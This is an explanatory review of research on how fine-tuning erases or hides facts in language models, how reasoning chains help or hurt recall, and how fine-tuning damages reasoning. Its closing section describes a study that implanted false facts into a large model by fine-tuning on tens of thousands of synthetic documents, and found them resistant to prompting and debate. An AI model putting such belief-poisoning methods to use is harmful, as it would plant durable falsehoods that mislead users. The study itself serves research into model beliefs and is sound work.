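*Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate of how much knowledge survives fine-tuning. It defines "spurious forgetting" as a loss of performance in which the model still has the knowledge but no longer applies it to the task. Zheng and colleagues trained a model from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

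At various points during training on new people, the researchers copied the model, retrained the copy for one epoch on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. A copy taken after the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%, and one taken at the end scored 96%. The retraining contained none of the tested facts, and a model can't deduce one invented person's birthday from another's, so nearly all of the tested facts must have stayed in the weights.

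The initial training lasted 80,000 steps, so these facts were probably stored far more firmly than an obscure birthplace would be in an ordinary model. The recovery also required a new round of training with half of the old questions, which may have rebuilt a connection that no prompt could have replaced. Zheng and colleagues' method of preventing the loss worked better than the alternatives. Freezing the bottom layers during training on new tasks raised final accuracy from 11% to 44%, while the best alternative reached 22%.

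Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, worked out how such a collapse can happen. They trained a model on two sets of invented people. The hometowns, employers and other answers for each set came from a separate group of names. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from the second set's group. Recall of the first set fell to 12%, partly recovered without further training on those people, and later declined again.

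The model represents questions about different people's hometowns similarly. At first, fine-tuning shifts these representations to favour the second group of towns for every such question, which lowers the scores of the correct answers for the first set of people. Even when those scores were lowest, 86% of the correct answers still ranked first among the first group of towns. Later in training, the model has to tell the new people apart. Each layer rescales its internal vectors to a fixed length, so a large shared shift shrinks the part that is specific to each person. Training therefore reverses some of the shift, and many of the old answers return.

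Meanwhile, a slower process damages facts one by one, much as Bergadena affects Milan in Kaplan and colleagues' account. When the new people's answers came from both groups, the shared push largely cancelled out, leaving only the slow decline. This may also explain why random identifiers did so little harm in the earlier experiment. Kaplan and colleagues had spread the countries almost evenly, so any similarity shared by all the names would not have pushed answers towards a particular country.

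To test a real language model, Palit and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on new facts whose answers didn't overlap with those of the old facts. They then subtracted a single direction, the largest one, from the change in each of 112 weight matrices. They calculated this from the fine-tuning itself, without using the old facts. Before fine-tuning, the model recalled 87% of the old facts. The table shows what happened afterwards, in percent:

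| New facts and training steps | Old facts, as trained | Old facts, after the edit | New facts, as trained | New facts, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people, 80 steps | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people, 400 steps | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products, 80 steps | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products, 400 steps | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

After 400 steps, the edit reversed about two thirds of the loss with invented people and three quarters with real products. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit also removed many of the new facts, but this wasn't the same as returning the model to an earlier stage of training. For real products, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new ones, while a model in ordinary training recalled only 72% of the old facts by the time it reached 66% of the new ones.

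With real products, the old facts never came back without the edit. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product hints at its maker, as a car model does at a carmaker, so the shared push remains useful and training doesn't remove it. Real fine-tuning data probably resembles the product data more than the data on people with randomly assigned employers, so developers can't count on longer training to repair the damage.

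Nobody knows how much of the factuality gap comes from a shared push. Gekhman and colleagues kept the answers to their test questions out of the training data, the condition that produced the collapse in these experiments. Kaplan and colleagues used many of the same countries for training and testing, which should produce more of the slow damage. If a shared push is involved, solved examples with known facts might counteract it by making other answers more likely, but this is untested.

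### Damage that remains

In the small models of Zucchet and colleagues, recall also collapsed early, but it recovered when they mixed some old biographies into the training data. That result alone doesn't show whether the models recovered the old facts or relearned them. To tell the two apart, Palit and colleagues, who include Zucchet, tested a very small network only on old facts that they never repeated. Repeating 16 of its 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Repetition largely prevented the disruption shared by all the old facts, but much of the damage to individual facts remained.

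Reversing the push in the larger model trained on biographies had a similar limit. Early on, removing the largest direction from each weight change raised recall of the first set of people from 12% to 57%. After 1,200 steps, it raised recall only from 29% to 37%. A version with feed-forward layers, which the first model lacked, kept far more of its facts, and the same edit raised its recall from 73% to 88%. The edit recovers less as training continues, but the remaining facts may not be lost, since a different edit or some retraining might bring back more.

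A study of real facts suggests the same risk but doesn't settle whether fine-tuning erased facts or blocked access to them. In *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition*, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2026) taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the identifiers of 400 terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary of biology. For example, the identifier for "mitochondrion" is GO:0005739. The model already knew only 22 of these identifiers, so almost all of the training facts were unfamiliar. It also knew 21 identifiers that were not in the training data.

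The model got 24 of these 43 known identifiers wrong at least once over 20 epochs. Most of the errors were on identifiers outside the training data. At any given point, a known identifier in the training data was about 90% less likely to go wrong than one outside it, so including known facts seems to protect those particular facts. But the sample is small, and a single wrong answer counted as a loss even if the model later got the identifier right again.

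Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi didn't try other prompts or retraining, so the 24 cases could include both erased facts and access failures. Before fine-tuning, they sampled 50 answers per term to find facts the model could produce only occasionally. Repeating this after fine-tuning would have identified at least some of the access failures. If an identifier is gone from the weights, reasoning is unlikely to help, because the number 0005739 can't be worked out from the meaning of "mitochondrion".

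## Why reasoning before answering can help a model recall facts

In an access failure, the fact is still in the model's weights, so a chain of thought might give the model another way to reach it. Researchers have studied this mainly in models trained to reason, using simple questions that require almost no reasoning. Many of these models recall more facts when they reason first, partly because they do more computation before answering and partly because they write down related facts.

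### The same model with reasoning on and off

*Thinking to Recall*, led by Zorik Gekhman, who also led the 2024 fine-tuning study, used Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Each of these models can either write a chain of thought first or answer immediately, with the same weights in both modes.

The team took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected subset of SimpleQA, and 1,000 from EntityQuestions. The EntityQuestions sample had only four kinds of question: who makes a product, which label represents a musician, who wrote a book and who someone is married to. All four have so many possible answers that a lucky guess is unlikely.

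For each question, the researchers sampled 100 answers in each mode and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If *c* of *n* samples are correct, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

A question with 5 correct answers out of 100 has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@10 of 42%.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both tests, and its advantage often widened as *k* grew. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, it nearly doubled some of the scores. If reasoning only made fairly likely answers slightly more likely, it would raise pass@1, but scores with and without reasoning would converge at larger *k*. Reasoning therefore seems to bring out answers that the model hardly ever gives directly. However, pass@100 gives full credit for one correct answer among 99 wrong ones, while someone who asks once gets only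 one answer.

Breaking complicated questions into parts doesn't explain why reasoning also helped on simple ones, and about 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one step. The researchers found no evidence that reasoning helped more on complex questions, though there were too few of these for a precise comparison. They tested two other explanations for the gains on simple questions.

### More computation before the answer

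A model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so more text before the answer allows more total computation. To test whether the extra computation alone helps, the researchers replaced each reasoning chain written by Gemini 2.5 Flash with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer.

Single-answer accuracy without reasoning was 0.206 on SimpleQA-Verified and 0.457 on EntityQuestions. With the filler, it rose to 0.262 and 0.554. The model might do better in reasoning mode simply because its developers trained it more in that mode, so the researchers also tested a single "Let me think." in reasoning mode. This short version did consistently worse than the long one, so length itself must have helped.

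In one example, the question was when the National Inventors Hall of Fame inducted Mary Engle Pennington, an American chemist. The model answered 2019 without reasoning and 2018, the correct year, with reasoning. Its chain of thought only restated the question and described a plan to search the web, which the model couldn't do. Long filler also led to 2018, but the single phrase did not. One question is weak evidence, especially when the wrong answer is only a year off, but the example illustrates how a chain of thought can help without containing useful information.

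On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit of filler text grew until the text reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily up to 16,384. No amount of filler matched full reasoning across the range of *k*, so the content of the reasoning must matter too.

### Related facts as a way to the answer

The chains tended to list candidate answers, describe searches or recall facts about the subject, and rarely contained logical derivations. The researchers suspected that the recalled facts make the answer easier to retrieve, an effect they call factual priming. An old theory of human memory similarly holds that thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to recall.

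To test this, they extracted the facts from each chain and removed any that repeated the question or linked it to the correct answer or the model's own answer. They then turned reasoning off and gave the model only the remaining facts as background. This recovered most of the pass@k gain from reasoning and did much better than meaningless text of similar length. With reasoning on and the list in place of the chain, the model matched full reasoning on EntityQuestions with far fewer tokens.

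In one example of how this can work, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly named Jitari Malla when asked directly for the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the first ten kings and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The researchers then turned reasoning off and gave the model the same list without the tenth king, and it again named Birendra. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named Prithvi Bir Bikram Shah, the seventh king.

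This example is unusually favourable because listing the kings also helps the model count. Once it has listed nine in order, it only has to recall who came next. A question about somebody's spouse has no such sequence, so the averages over many questions are better evidence than this example.

A list might also give the answer away indirectly by mentioning the right person without saying that they are the answer. The researchers therefore tried a version without any fact that mentioned the correct answer. The benefit shrank, but the list still did considerably better than meaningless text.

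### False facts in the chain

The model writes these facts itself, so some are false. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash check every extracted fact with web search, then compared chains whose facts were all correct with chains that contained at least one false fact. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the chains with all correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of the chains with a false fact. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

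These gaps exaggerate the harm, because a model that knows little about a subject tends to get both the related facts and the answer wrong. To control for this, the researchers compared chains for the same question, using only questions with at least ten chains of each type. They plotted the success rate of chains with false facts against that of fully correct chains. A slope of 1 through the origin would mean no difference. The fitted slopes were 0.84 and 0.86, so the harm remained but was much smaller than in the raw figures.

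Finally, they estimated what would happen if the model kept only its better chains. The table gives single-answer accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Flash in percent. The last three rows leave out 25 SimpleQA-Verified questions and 39 EntityQuestions for which some type of chain was missing:

| Text before the answer | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6 | 45.7 |
| Filler as long as the original chain | 26.2 | 55.4 |
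| Any chain | 27.9 | 56.9 |
| Only chains that contain facts | 30.2 | 58.4 |
| Only chains whose facts are all correct | 31.3 | 59.8 |

For single answers, filler seems to provide most of the benefit of reasoning, and correct facts add a few points. The gains from selecting chains with correct facts are hard to use directly, since a system that can check every fact with web search could look up the answer instead. They may be more useful in training, where developers could reward such chains.

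### Stored facts and missing ones

If reasoning works by improving retrieval, it should help mostly with facts the model has stored. Calderon and colleagues examined this with the encoding test described earlier. One passage is about three former members of the band Friends Again who formed Love and Money in Glasgow with a bassist, and the model has to name the bassist (Bobby Paterson).

The standard for knowing a fact is higher. The model must answer four questions about it without the passage, two asking for the bassist and two asking for the band. It attempts each question eight times, and more than half of its gradable answers to each must be correct. GPT-5 had encoded 95% of the facts but knew only 62% without reasoning.

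The published figures also allow a comparison between models that developers trained to reason and models that reasoned only because a prompt told them to. The table shows what percentage of the facts a model did not know directly became known with reasoning:

| Model | Source of the reasoning | Encoded facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Training | 64 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Training | 58 | 16 |
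| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Training | 42 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompt | 34 | 7 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters | Prompt | 21 | 2 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion parameters | Prompt | 18 | 2 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | Prompt | 11 | 1 |

In every model, reasoning helped far more with encoded facts than with unencoded ones. The figures for unencoded facts in the top two rows are imprecise, because these models had failed to encode only a few dozen to a hundred facts. All the percentages also slightly overstate the benefit of reasoning, because they exclude facts that a model got right without reasoning but wrong after it.

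The encoding test also has a weakness. Its passage supplies related facts, much like the lists in the priming experiment, so the facts that pass may be ones the model recalls especially well when given related facts. This could make reasoning look more dependent on storage than it is. But the facts are hard to guess, so a model that can name Bobby Paterson after reading about his bandmates has almost certainly stored the connection.

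Reasoning also helped most where direct recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most visited. It directly recalled only 63% of the encoded facts from the obscure pages and 85% of those from the popular ones, and reasoning raised these figures by 20 and 11 points. Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts does the most harm to facts that a model knows less securely, so a chain of thought may help most with those facts.

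The results for the Gemma models are less encouraging, because step-by-step prompting made them more likely to get at least one of eight answers right but less likely to get most of them right. It seems to have made their answers more varied without making recall more reliable. Models trained to reason improved on both measures, and GPT-4.1 improved slightly on both with only a prompt. Calderon and colleagues suggest that reasoning may need dedicated training to help with recall, but the models also differ in size and many other ways.

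### Better recall without better reasoning

A chain-of-thought prompt adds little when a model already reasons by default. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Melody Ma and John Hewitt report that the "think step-by-step" instruction raised scores by only 0.8 points on average across their four models. Preventing three of the models from reasoning lowered their scores by 6.9 points. The second figure is more relevant to the controlled comparison, whose direct prompts also produced answers without reasoning.

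Individual gains vary widely around the averages. On TriviaQA, reasoning raised GPT-OSS-20B's score from 45.2% to 60.1%, but it raised the score of a model with 1.5 billion parameters only from 11.8% to 12.7%.

The two researchers then trained GPT-OSS-20B with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended on the final answer and its format, not on the quality of the reasoning. Accuracy on new TriviaQA questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 30.7% to 34.9%. Accuracy on SimpleQA rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which could be due to chance.

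The chains became only slightly longer, from 94 to 107 tokens on average, and didn't look better reasoned. When asked who wrote *Plain Tales from the Hills*, the original model first brought up Rabindranath Tagore and then answered "Abdul Hamid", while the trained model named Rudyard Kipling immediately.

By contrast, supervised fine-tuning lowered the model's score. Ma and Hewitt trained other copies of the model on the TriviaQA questions with only a brief filler phrase in place of the reasoning. By a similar measure, these copies scored about 26%, well below what the original model scored even with reasoning turned off. Ma and Hewitt didn't separate training facts the model already knew from unfamiliar ones, so either the unfamiliar facts or the missing reasoning could have caused the drop.

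Yang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning improved recall even though the models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 30.2% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 23.5% to 31.4% on PopQA. Prompting the models to reason step by step without this training gave smaller gains.

This training seems to have made the models more likely to give answers that they already gave occasionally. On Natural Questions, one or two samples from a trained model were often as good as 16 or 32 from the original, but with 256 samples the two models did about equally well. When the original models got a question wrong but 9 to 16 of 128 samples had been right, training corrected the answer about half the time. It brought almost no improvement on SimpleQA, where the models had rarely been right.

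A chain of thought is therefore only one way to help a model recall a fact it has trouble accessing. Reinforcement learning might also restore facts that a model lost when it was fine-tuned on unfamiliar ones, but unlike prompting, it changes the model's weights, and neither team tested it on a model that had lost facts this way.

### Questions that reasoning gets wrong

Other comparisons show smaller benefits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compared 30 pairs of models with and without reasoning and found that reasoning improved accuracy in 18. Across all 30 pairs, the average change was +2.3 points, with individual changes from −11.0 to +17.3. The gains were largest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the hardest. Many of the losses came from models declining to answer more often. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports negligible benefits on knowledge tasks,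 but these included finding facts in long documents and spotting unanswerable questions, which don't measure recall from the model's weights.

An average gain can also hide answers that reasoning made worse. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, counted changes in both directions on TriviaQA for five sizes of Qwen3. The figures are percentages of all questions:

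| Parameters | Wrong directly, right with reasoning | Right directly, wrong with reasoning | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| 4 billion | 12.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| 14 billion | 10.5 | 6.8 | 3.7 |
| 32 billion | 10.2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |

When it reasoned first, the 8-billion-parameter model got about one in seven of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without reasoning. Some changes in both directions are probably due to chance, since a model can give different answers to the same question. But the chains of thought behind the newly wrong answers often contained phrases such as "But wait" and "I'm getting confused", which suggests that reasoning led the model away from facts it could already produce. A similar effect may explain why the step-by-step prompt slightly lowered the score of the known-tuned Mistral Instruct model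 in the controlled comparison.

Reasoning before answering doesn't always help a model recall facts, and reasoning for longer helps even less reliably. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* covers 14 reasoning models, most of which did not become steadily more accurate as they reasoned for longer. The accuracy of o4-mini hardly changed when it wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens. The share of SimpleQA questions that GPT-OSS-20B answered wrongly was 25 percentage points higher at high reasoning effort than at low effort, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined to answer at low effort.

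In one chain, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that a researcher had received an honour "maybe in 2005". It then made up supporting details, wrote that it was "fairly sure" and wrongly answered 2005. On SimpleQA, its wrong final answers first appeared 46% of the way through the chain at low effort and 17% at high effort. Much of the extra reasoning therefore came after the model had written the wrong answer.

The same study found that turning reasoning on did not always help. On SimpleQA, Qwen3-8B fell from 3.8% to 3.3% and Qwen3-14B from 4.0% to 3.4%. Both models improved on questions that combine several facts, which require more reasoning.

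More reasoning doesn't always lead to more false answers. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models at the limits of their knowledge, found that reasoning models hallucinated more often than other models, but that GPT-OSS-20B hallucinated less often at medium reasoning effort than at low effort. However, at medium and high effort, the model often ran out of tokens before it finished.

The effect of reasoning on recall also depends on how the model learned to reason. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, compared reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, trained with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, scored 79.0% on TriviaQA, compared with 76.8% for DeepSeek-V3. But a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained only with supervised fine-tuning on another model's chains of thought scored 47.2%, compared with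 63.2% for the base model. Training and reasoning both changed in these comparisons, so the drop may come from damage to the weights. Still, models that write long chains do not always recall more.

There is also a limit that no amount of reasoning can overcome. *Test-Time Scaling* includes a theorem about arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't infer from anything else. Suppose a question has *m* equally likely answers, and let *I* be the amount of information that the trained model contains about the correct one. For any method that only queries the model, however often,

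$$\Pr[\text{no correct answer}] \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{I + \log 2}{\log m}$$

With 1,000 possible answers and no stored information (*I* = 0), the model must fail at least 90% of the time. A blind guess actually fails 99.9% of the time, so the bound is loose. If the model has stored the fact fully, *I* equals log *m* and the bound drops below zero, so it imposes no limit. The theorem therefore implies that reasoning can't supply a missing fact, but it can't be used to predict whether reasoning will recover a stored one.

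### From these models to fine-tuned ones

None of the models in these experiments had been damaged by fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts, and most had been trained to reason. The Llama and Mistral base models in the controlled comparison had only worked examples to imitate. Extra computation and factual priming could therefore explain the narrowed gap, but no experiment has shown that either one caused it.

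Extra computation seems the less likely of the two explanations. Early studies, including one by Wei and colleagues, found that filler text didn't help older models, and later researchers got a benefit by training models specifically to use it. A base model that has never learned to reason may gain little from longer output alone.

Factual priming fits the experiment better, because the worked examples lead the model to write related facts about each new entity. Under the associative-memory account, writing that Milan is the capital of Lombardy could raise Italy's score above Greece's again. But fine-tuning may have damaged the related facts too, and a chain of thought that wrongly places Milan near Athens would probably make the answer worse.

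Prompting appears to make the Gemma models' answers more varied, but that alone can't explain the narrowing. Variety helps when a model gets several attempts, and Gong and colleagues took only one greedy answer per question.

*From Storage to Access* (2026) points out that when a model writes freely before answering, researchers can only infer better access to stored facts from changes in its answers. Replacing the chains would test this more directly. Researchers could give an unknown-tuned model filler of the same length, then facts from its own chains, then facts from the known-tuned model's chains, removing any that reveal the answer. If the model did well with the other model's facts but poorly with its own, fine-tuning would have damaged its ability to write useful related facts more than its ability to use them.

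## When fine-tuning damages the reasoning itself

In the controlled comparison, the models learned unfamiliar facts from direct questions and saw reasoning steps only in the prompt. Dang and colleagues also tested models that learned unfamiliar facts from examples with written reasoning steps. Average accuracy on the affected reasoning tasks fell from 70% to 39%. In some cases the model could still give the same facts when asked directly, so step-by-step reasoning had become less reliable than answering directly.

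### Unfamiliar facts inside the steps

The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a major. They first trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on rewritten biographies of 2,000 of these people. Half of the 2,000 were for fine-tuning and half for testing. The training left out the other 1,000 people, so facts about them were unfamiliar to the model.

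Four direct questions ask for one attribute each. Twelve reasoning tasks, three per attribute, require an inference from an attribute, and their training answers spell out the steps. For example, when the question is which field Darreus Hsiao's major belongs to, the answer first states that the major is dentistry, then that dentistry belongs to medicine, and ends with "Medicine". Other tasks ask whether someone's birth year is odd, which of two people died first, or which letters begin and end each word in the name of someone's university.

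One copy of the model learned all 16 tasks from known people. Twelve other copies each had unfamiliar people in one reasoning task and known people in the other 15. This table averages the paper's detailed scores over those twelve copies, in percent. All the invented people in the tests were ones whose biographies the model had read:

| Test | All training facts known | One reasoning task unfamiliar |
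|---|---|---|
| The same reasoning task | 70.3 | 39.1 |
| Other reasoning tasks, same attribute | 70.3 | 70.4 |
| Reasoning tasks, other attributes | 70.3 | 70.0 |
| Direct questions, same attribute | 55.3 | 52.5 |
| Direct questions, other attributes | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| Direct questions about real entities | 28.6 | 27.9 |

Dang and colleagues report losses in all six groups. In the detailed scores, nearly all the damage was to the task with the unfamiliar people. Losses on direct questions were small, and there was no clear change on the other reasoning tasks.

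### Where the chain fails

One task asks for the tenth anniversary of somebody's death, which requires recalling the year of death and adding ten. The copy trained only on known people answered 67.7% of these questions correctly, and 66.5% of questions that asked directly for the year of death. A copy trained on the anniversary task with unfamiliar people got only 9.1% of the anniversaries right but still gave the correct year of death 66.9% of the time.

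The model hadn't lost the years, and it could probably still add ten, since the additions in its training examples were all correct. It probably fails at the first step, where it writes the year of death. Training on unfamiliar people teaches the model to write a year without recalling it, and it seems to do this even for people whose year of death it could recall. Every later step then uses the wrong year.

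Dang and colleagues didn't count errors in the first step separately, but other scores fit this explanation. On the question of whether a birth year is odd, a wrong year still gives the right answer about half the time. If *p* is the share of years the model recalls correctly, its expected accuracy is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{2} = \frac{1+p}{2}$$

The copy trained on known people scored 77.7%, which implies that it recalled 55% of the years, close to its 57.8% on direct questions. Training on unfamiliar people lowered the score to 64.3%, which implies that it recalled only 29% of them. The loss was smallest, from 91.4% to 84.9%, when the question was who died first, which often takes only a rough idea of the two years.

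Whether the first reasoning step fails also depends on the question. After training on unfamiliar people, the model's accuracy at naming the field of a person's major fell from 77.3% to 60.3%. But the same trained model scored slightly higher than before on whether two people's majors belong to the same field, even though that answer begins with the same kind of sentence. This looks like a failure to access knowledge the model still has, because it can recall the major after one question but often not after the other.

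Asking for the year first and then doing the addition might avoid many of these errors. That wouldn't work everywhere, because some copies also got worse at direct questions. For example, training a copy to compare the majors of two unfamiliar people lowered its accuracy on direct questions about majors from 29.7% to 15.7%.

Including reasoning steps in the training examples didn't reduce the harm. In a separate experiment with only direct questions, replacing known people with unfamiliar ones for one attribute lowered accuracy on that attribute from 54.0% to 24.9%. That 29-point loss is close to the 31 points lost on the reasoning tasks. Using a larger model helped little in the direct-question experiment. After one epoch, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had lost 81% of its accuracy on the affected attribute, and a 32-billion-parameter one had lost 74%.

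Early stopping would not have helped much either, because the small model had already lost 52% of its accuracy on the affected attribute after one epoch, about as much as after twenty. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, by contrast, most of the damage came late, perhaps because their mixed training sets let the model learn each kind of question from known facts first.

Dang and colleagues have some evidence for that. When they replaced a growing share of the known people for one attribute and kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly until the unfamiliar people dominated. When they also removed the remaining known people, even a few unfamiliar ones severely reduced accuracy. But these training sets contained very few examples of that attribute, which may also have hurt accuracy. A control with equally few known examples would show how much this contributed.

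### Attention and shared wording

Training on unfamiliar facts reduces the model's attention to the name in the question. Dang and colleagues measured this attention just as the model began to write the recalled fact. In a reasoning task, the model writes that fact in the first step, where the chain seems to fail.

Training on known people seems to increase attention to the name. When the researchers trained the model only on known people but kept its attention close to its original state, attention to names was 9.2% lower than after ordinary training, and accuracy was 3.7% lower. Attention is a fixed total divided among all the tokens, so reducing attention to the name increases attention to the other words. If the model relies on those words instead, its errors should spread to other questions that contain them.

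The researchers tested this by rewriting the reasoning questions. They compared the copy trained on unfamiliar people with the one trained on known people on each version:

| Test question | Example | Share of tokens in common | Loss of accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | What field does X's major belong to? | 1.00 | 25.57 |
| Similar words, same meaning | Which field does X's major belong to? | 0.97 | 18.80 |
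| Similar words, different meaning | What is the first letter of that field? | 0.89 | 16.61 |
| Different words, same meaning | To which academic discipline can X's major be assigned? | 0.62 | 6.65 |
| Different words, different meaning | Another reasoning task about majors | 0.52 | 5.90 |

The damage depends far more on shared wording than on shared meaning. It is more than twice as large for questions that ask for something else in nearly the same words as it is for paraphrases.

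The order of these losses is more informative than their size. It isn't clear whether they are percentage points or shares of the original accuracy, and neither reading matches the detailed scores. The detailed scores show an average loss of 31 points on the identical task, or about 48% of the original accuracy, and no loss on the other tasks about the same attribute. Unusual wording may also have lowered the scores of the copy trained on known people, which would make the measured loss smaller even if the other copy did no better.

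Gong and colleagues, by contrast, found that a large factuality gap remained after the questions were reworded. Their unknown-tuned models had learned every kind of question from unfamiliar facts, so no wording was linked to successful recall. In the experiment by Dang and colleagues, 15 of the 16 tasks used known people, so a reworded question could resemble one of those tasks. The questions also differ, since a short question about a birthplace leaves less to reword than a reasoning task does. Rewording may therefore help when only a small part of the fine-tuning data is unfamiliar, but help little when all of it is.

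### Repair with known facts

If training on known facts draws the model's attention back to the name, adding some of these facts at the end of fine-tuning should repair part of the damage. Dang and colleagues call this method KnownPatch. They trained the model on direct questions about unfamiliar people for all four attributes, then on examples about known people, which made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the total.

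With 20% at the end, accuracy on direct questions came close to that of a model trained only on known people, and accuracy on real entities was slightly higher. Shuffling the same examples worked less well, so their timing matters. Even 5% at the end was clearly better than shuffling. The method also helped with an attribute for which the final examples included no known people.

The final examples contained none of the facts in the test, so the model must still have stored many of the facts it had stopped producing. But restoring them required changing the weights, as in the retraining experiments described earlier. Known examples in a prompt might draw the model's attention to the name in a similar but weaker way, which would fit the finding that they worked better than unfamiliar examples in the controlled comparison, but nobody has measured attention in that setting.

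### Models that lose the habit of reasoning

A step-by-step prompt can also fail because the fine-tuned model no longer writes useful steps. The evidence for this comes from mathematics and classification tasks. It concerns reasoning skill, not recall of facts.

An early study, *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2024), fine-tuned GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on medical and commonsense questions without reasoning steps, and on mathematics problems with them. After fine-tuning, the models were often less accurate when prompted to reason step by step, especially the Llama model, and all three became worse at school mathematics.

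Lobo and colleagues also cut off the reasoning partway and asked the model for an answer. If the answer is the same as after the full chain, the missing steps probably had little influence on it. Fine-tuning the smaller models on tasks that need little reasoning tended to make these unchanged answers more common. A chain that doesn't influence the answer can't help the model recall a fact, except perhaps through the extra computation involved in generating it.

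In a more extreme case, the reasoning disappeared. Bhalerao, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *GRADE*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to judge whether a tutor had identified a student's mistake, answering only "Yes", "No" or "To some extent". The model scored 0.72 out of 1 with its reasoning mode off and 0.22 with it on. With the mode on, the reasoning section was empty, and the model wrote out solutions to the student's mathematics problem instead of giving a label.

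Reasoning mode had made almost no difference before fine-tuning, so combining it with fine-tuning must have caused the failure. Much of the low score came from answers in the wrong form. When Bhalerao and colleagues added 1,000 synthetic examples to the training data, the score with reasoning returned to 0.72.

Training on bare answers doesn't always do such damage. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, compared two copies of a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. One had studied 579 worked mathematics solutions about eight times each, and the other had studied 4,480 solutions once each. Both solved about 95% of the test problems. Sheikh then trained them a little further, at a high learning rate, on puzzles with bare answers or on everyday instructions, and started each test answer with the marker that opens the reasoning section:

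| Copy | Before further training | After everyday instructions | After bare answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated solutions | 95.4 | 59.3 | 22.5 |
| Each solution once | 94.6 | 94.7 | 94.8 |

The copy trained on each solution once lost nothing, so the harm depended on how the model had learned to reason. The size of the harm was unpredictable, as the difference between the two copies after the instruction training varied almost fivefold across sets of repeated solutions.

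Sheikh tried to restore the damaged reasoning without retraining. Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra loss after fine-tuning on the everyday instructions, but only 6.5% after fine-tuning on the bare answers. Preventing the model from ending its turn before it had closed its reasoning section recovered 43% after the everyday instructions and nothing after the bare answers.

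Five training updates on worked mathematics solutions closed nearly the whole gap. Twenty updates on reasoning about ordinary, mostly non-mathematical requests closed it equally well, so the model can't have been relearning mathematics. The skill was still in the weights, and a little training could recover it when pressure at test time could not.

The models in the controlled comparison could evidently still use worked examples, because their scores rose when the prompts included them. But those prompts had four examples showing the format to follow. A fine-tuned model told only to think step by step may not do so, and a low score would then be weak evidence about which facts it has stored. Researchers should therefore check that the model actually wrote a chain of thought.

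### When the false fact was the training target

In the experiments on unfamiliar facts, the training answers were correct, and errors about other facts were a side effect. Fine-tuning data can also contain false answers, which the model learns directly.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) deliberately implanted false facts. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, written as if it were true. One set gives the standard temperature for baking a cake as 450°F instead of 350°F. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages, then tested whether it would abandon the false fact under scrutiny.

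Prompting rarely corrected the false facts that fine-tuning introduced. In one test, the prompt told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced the share of answers that agreed with the false fact. The model also held its position through four rounds of debate with another language model that pointed out contradictions. It gave up the false fact much more easily when the fact was only in the prompt and not trained into the model.

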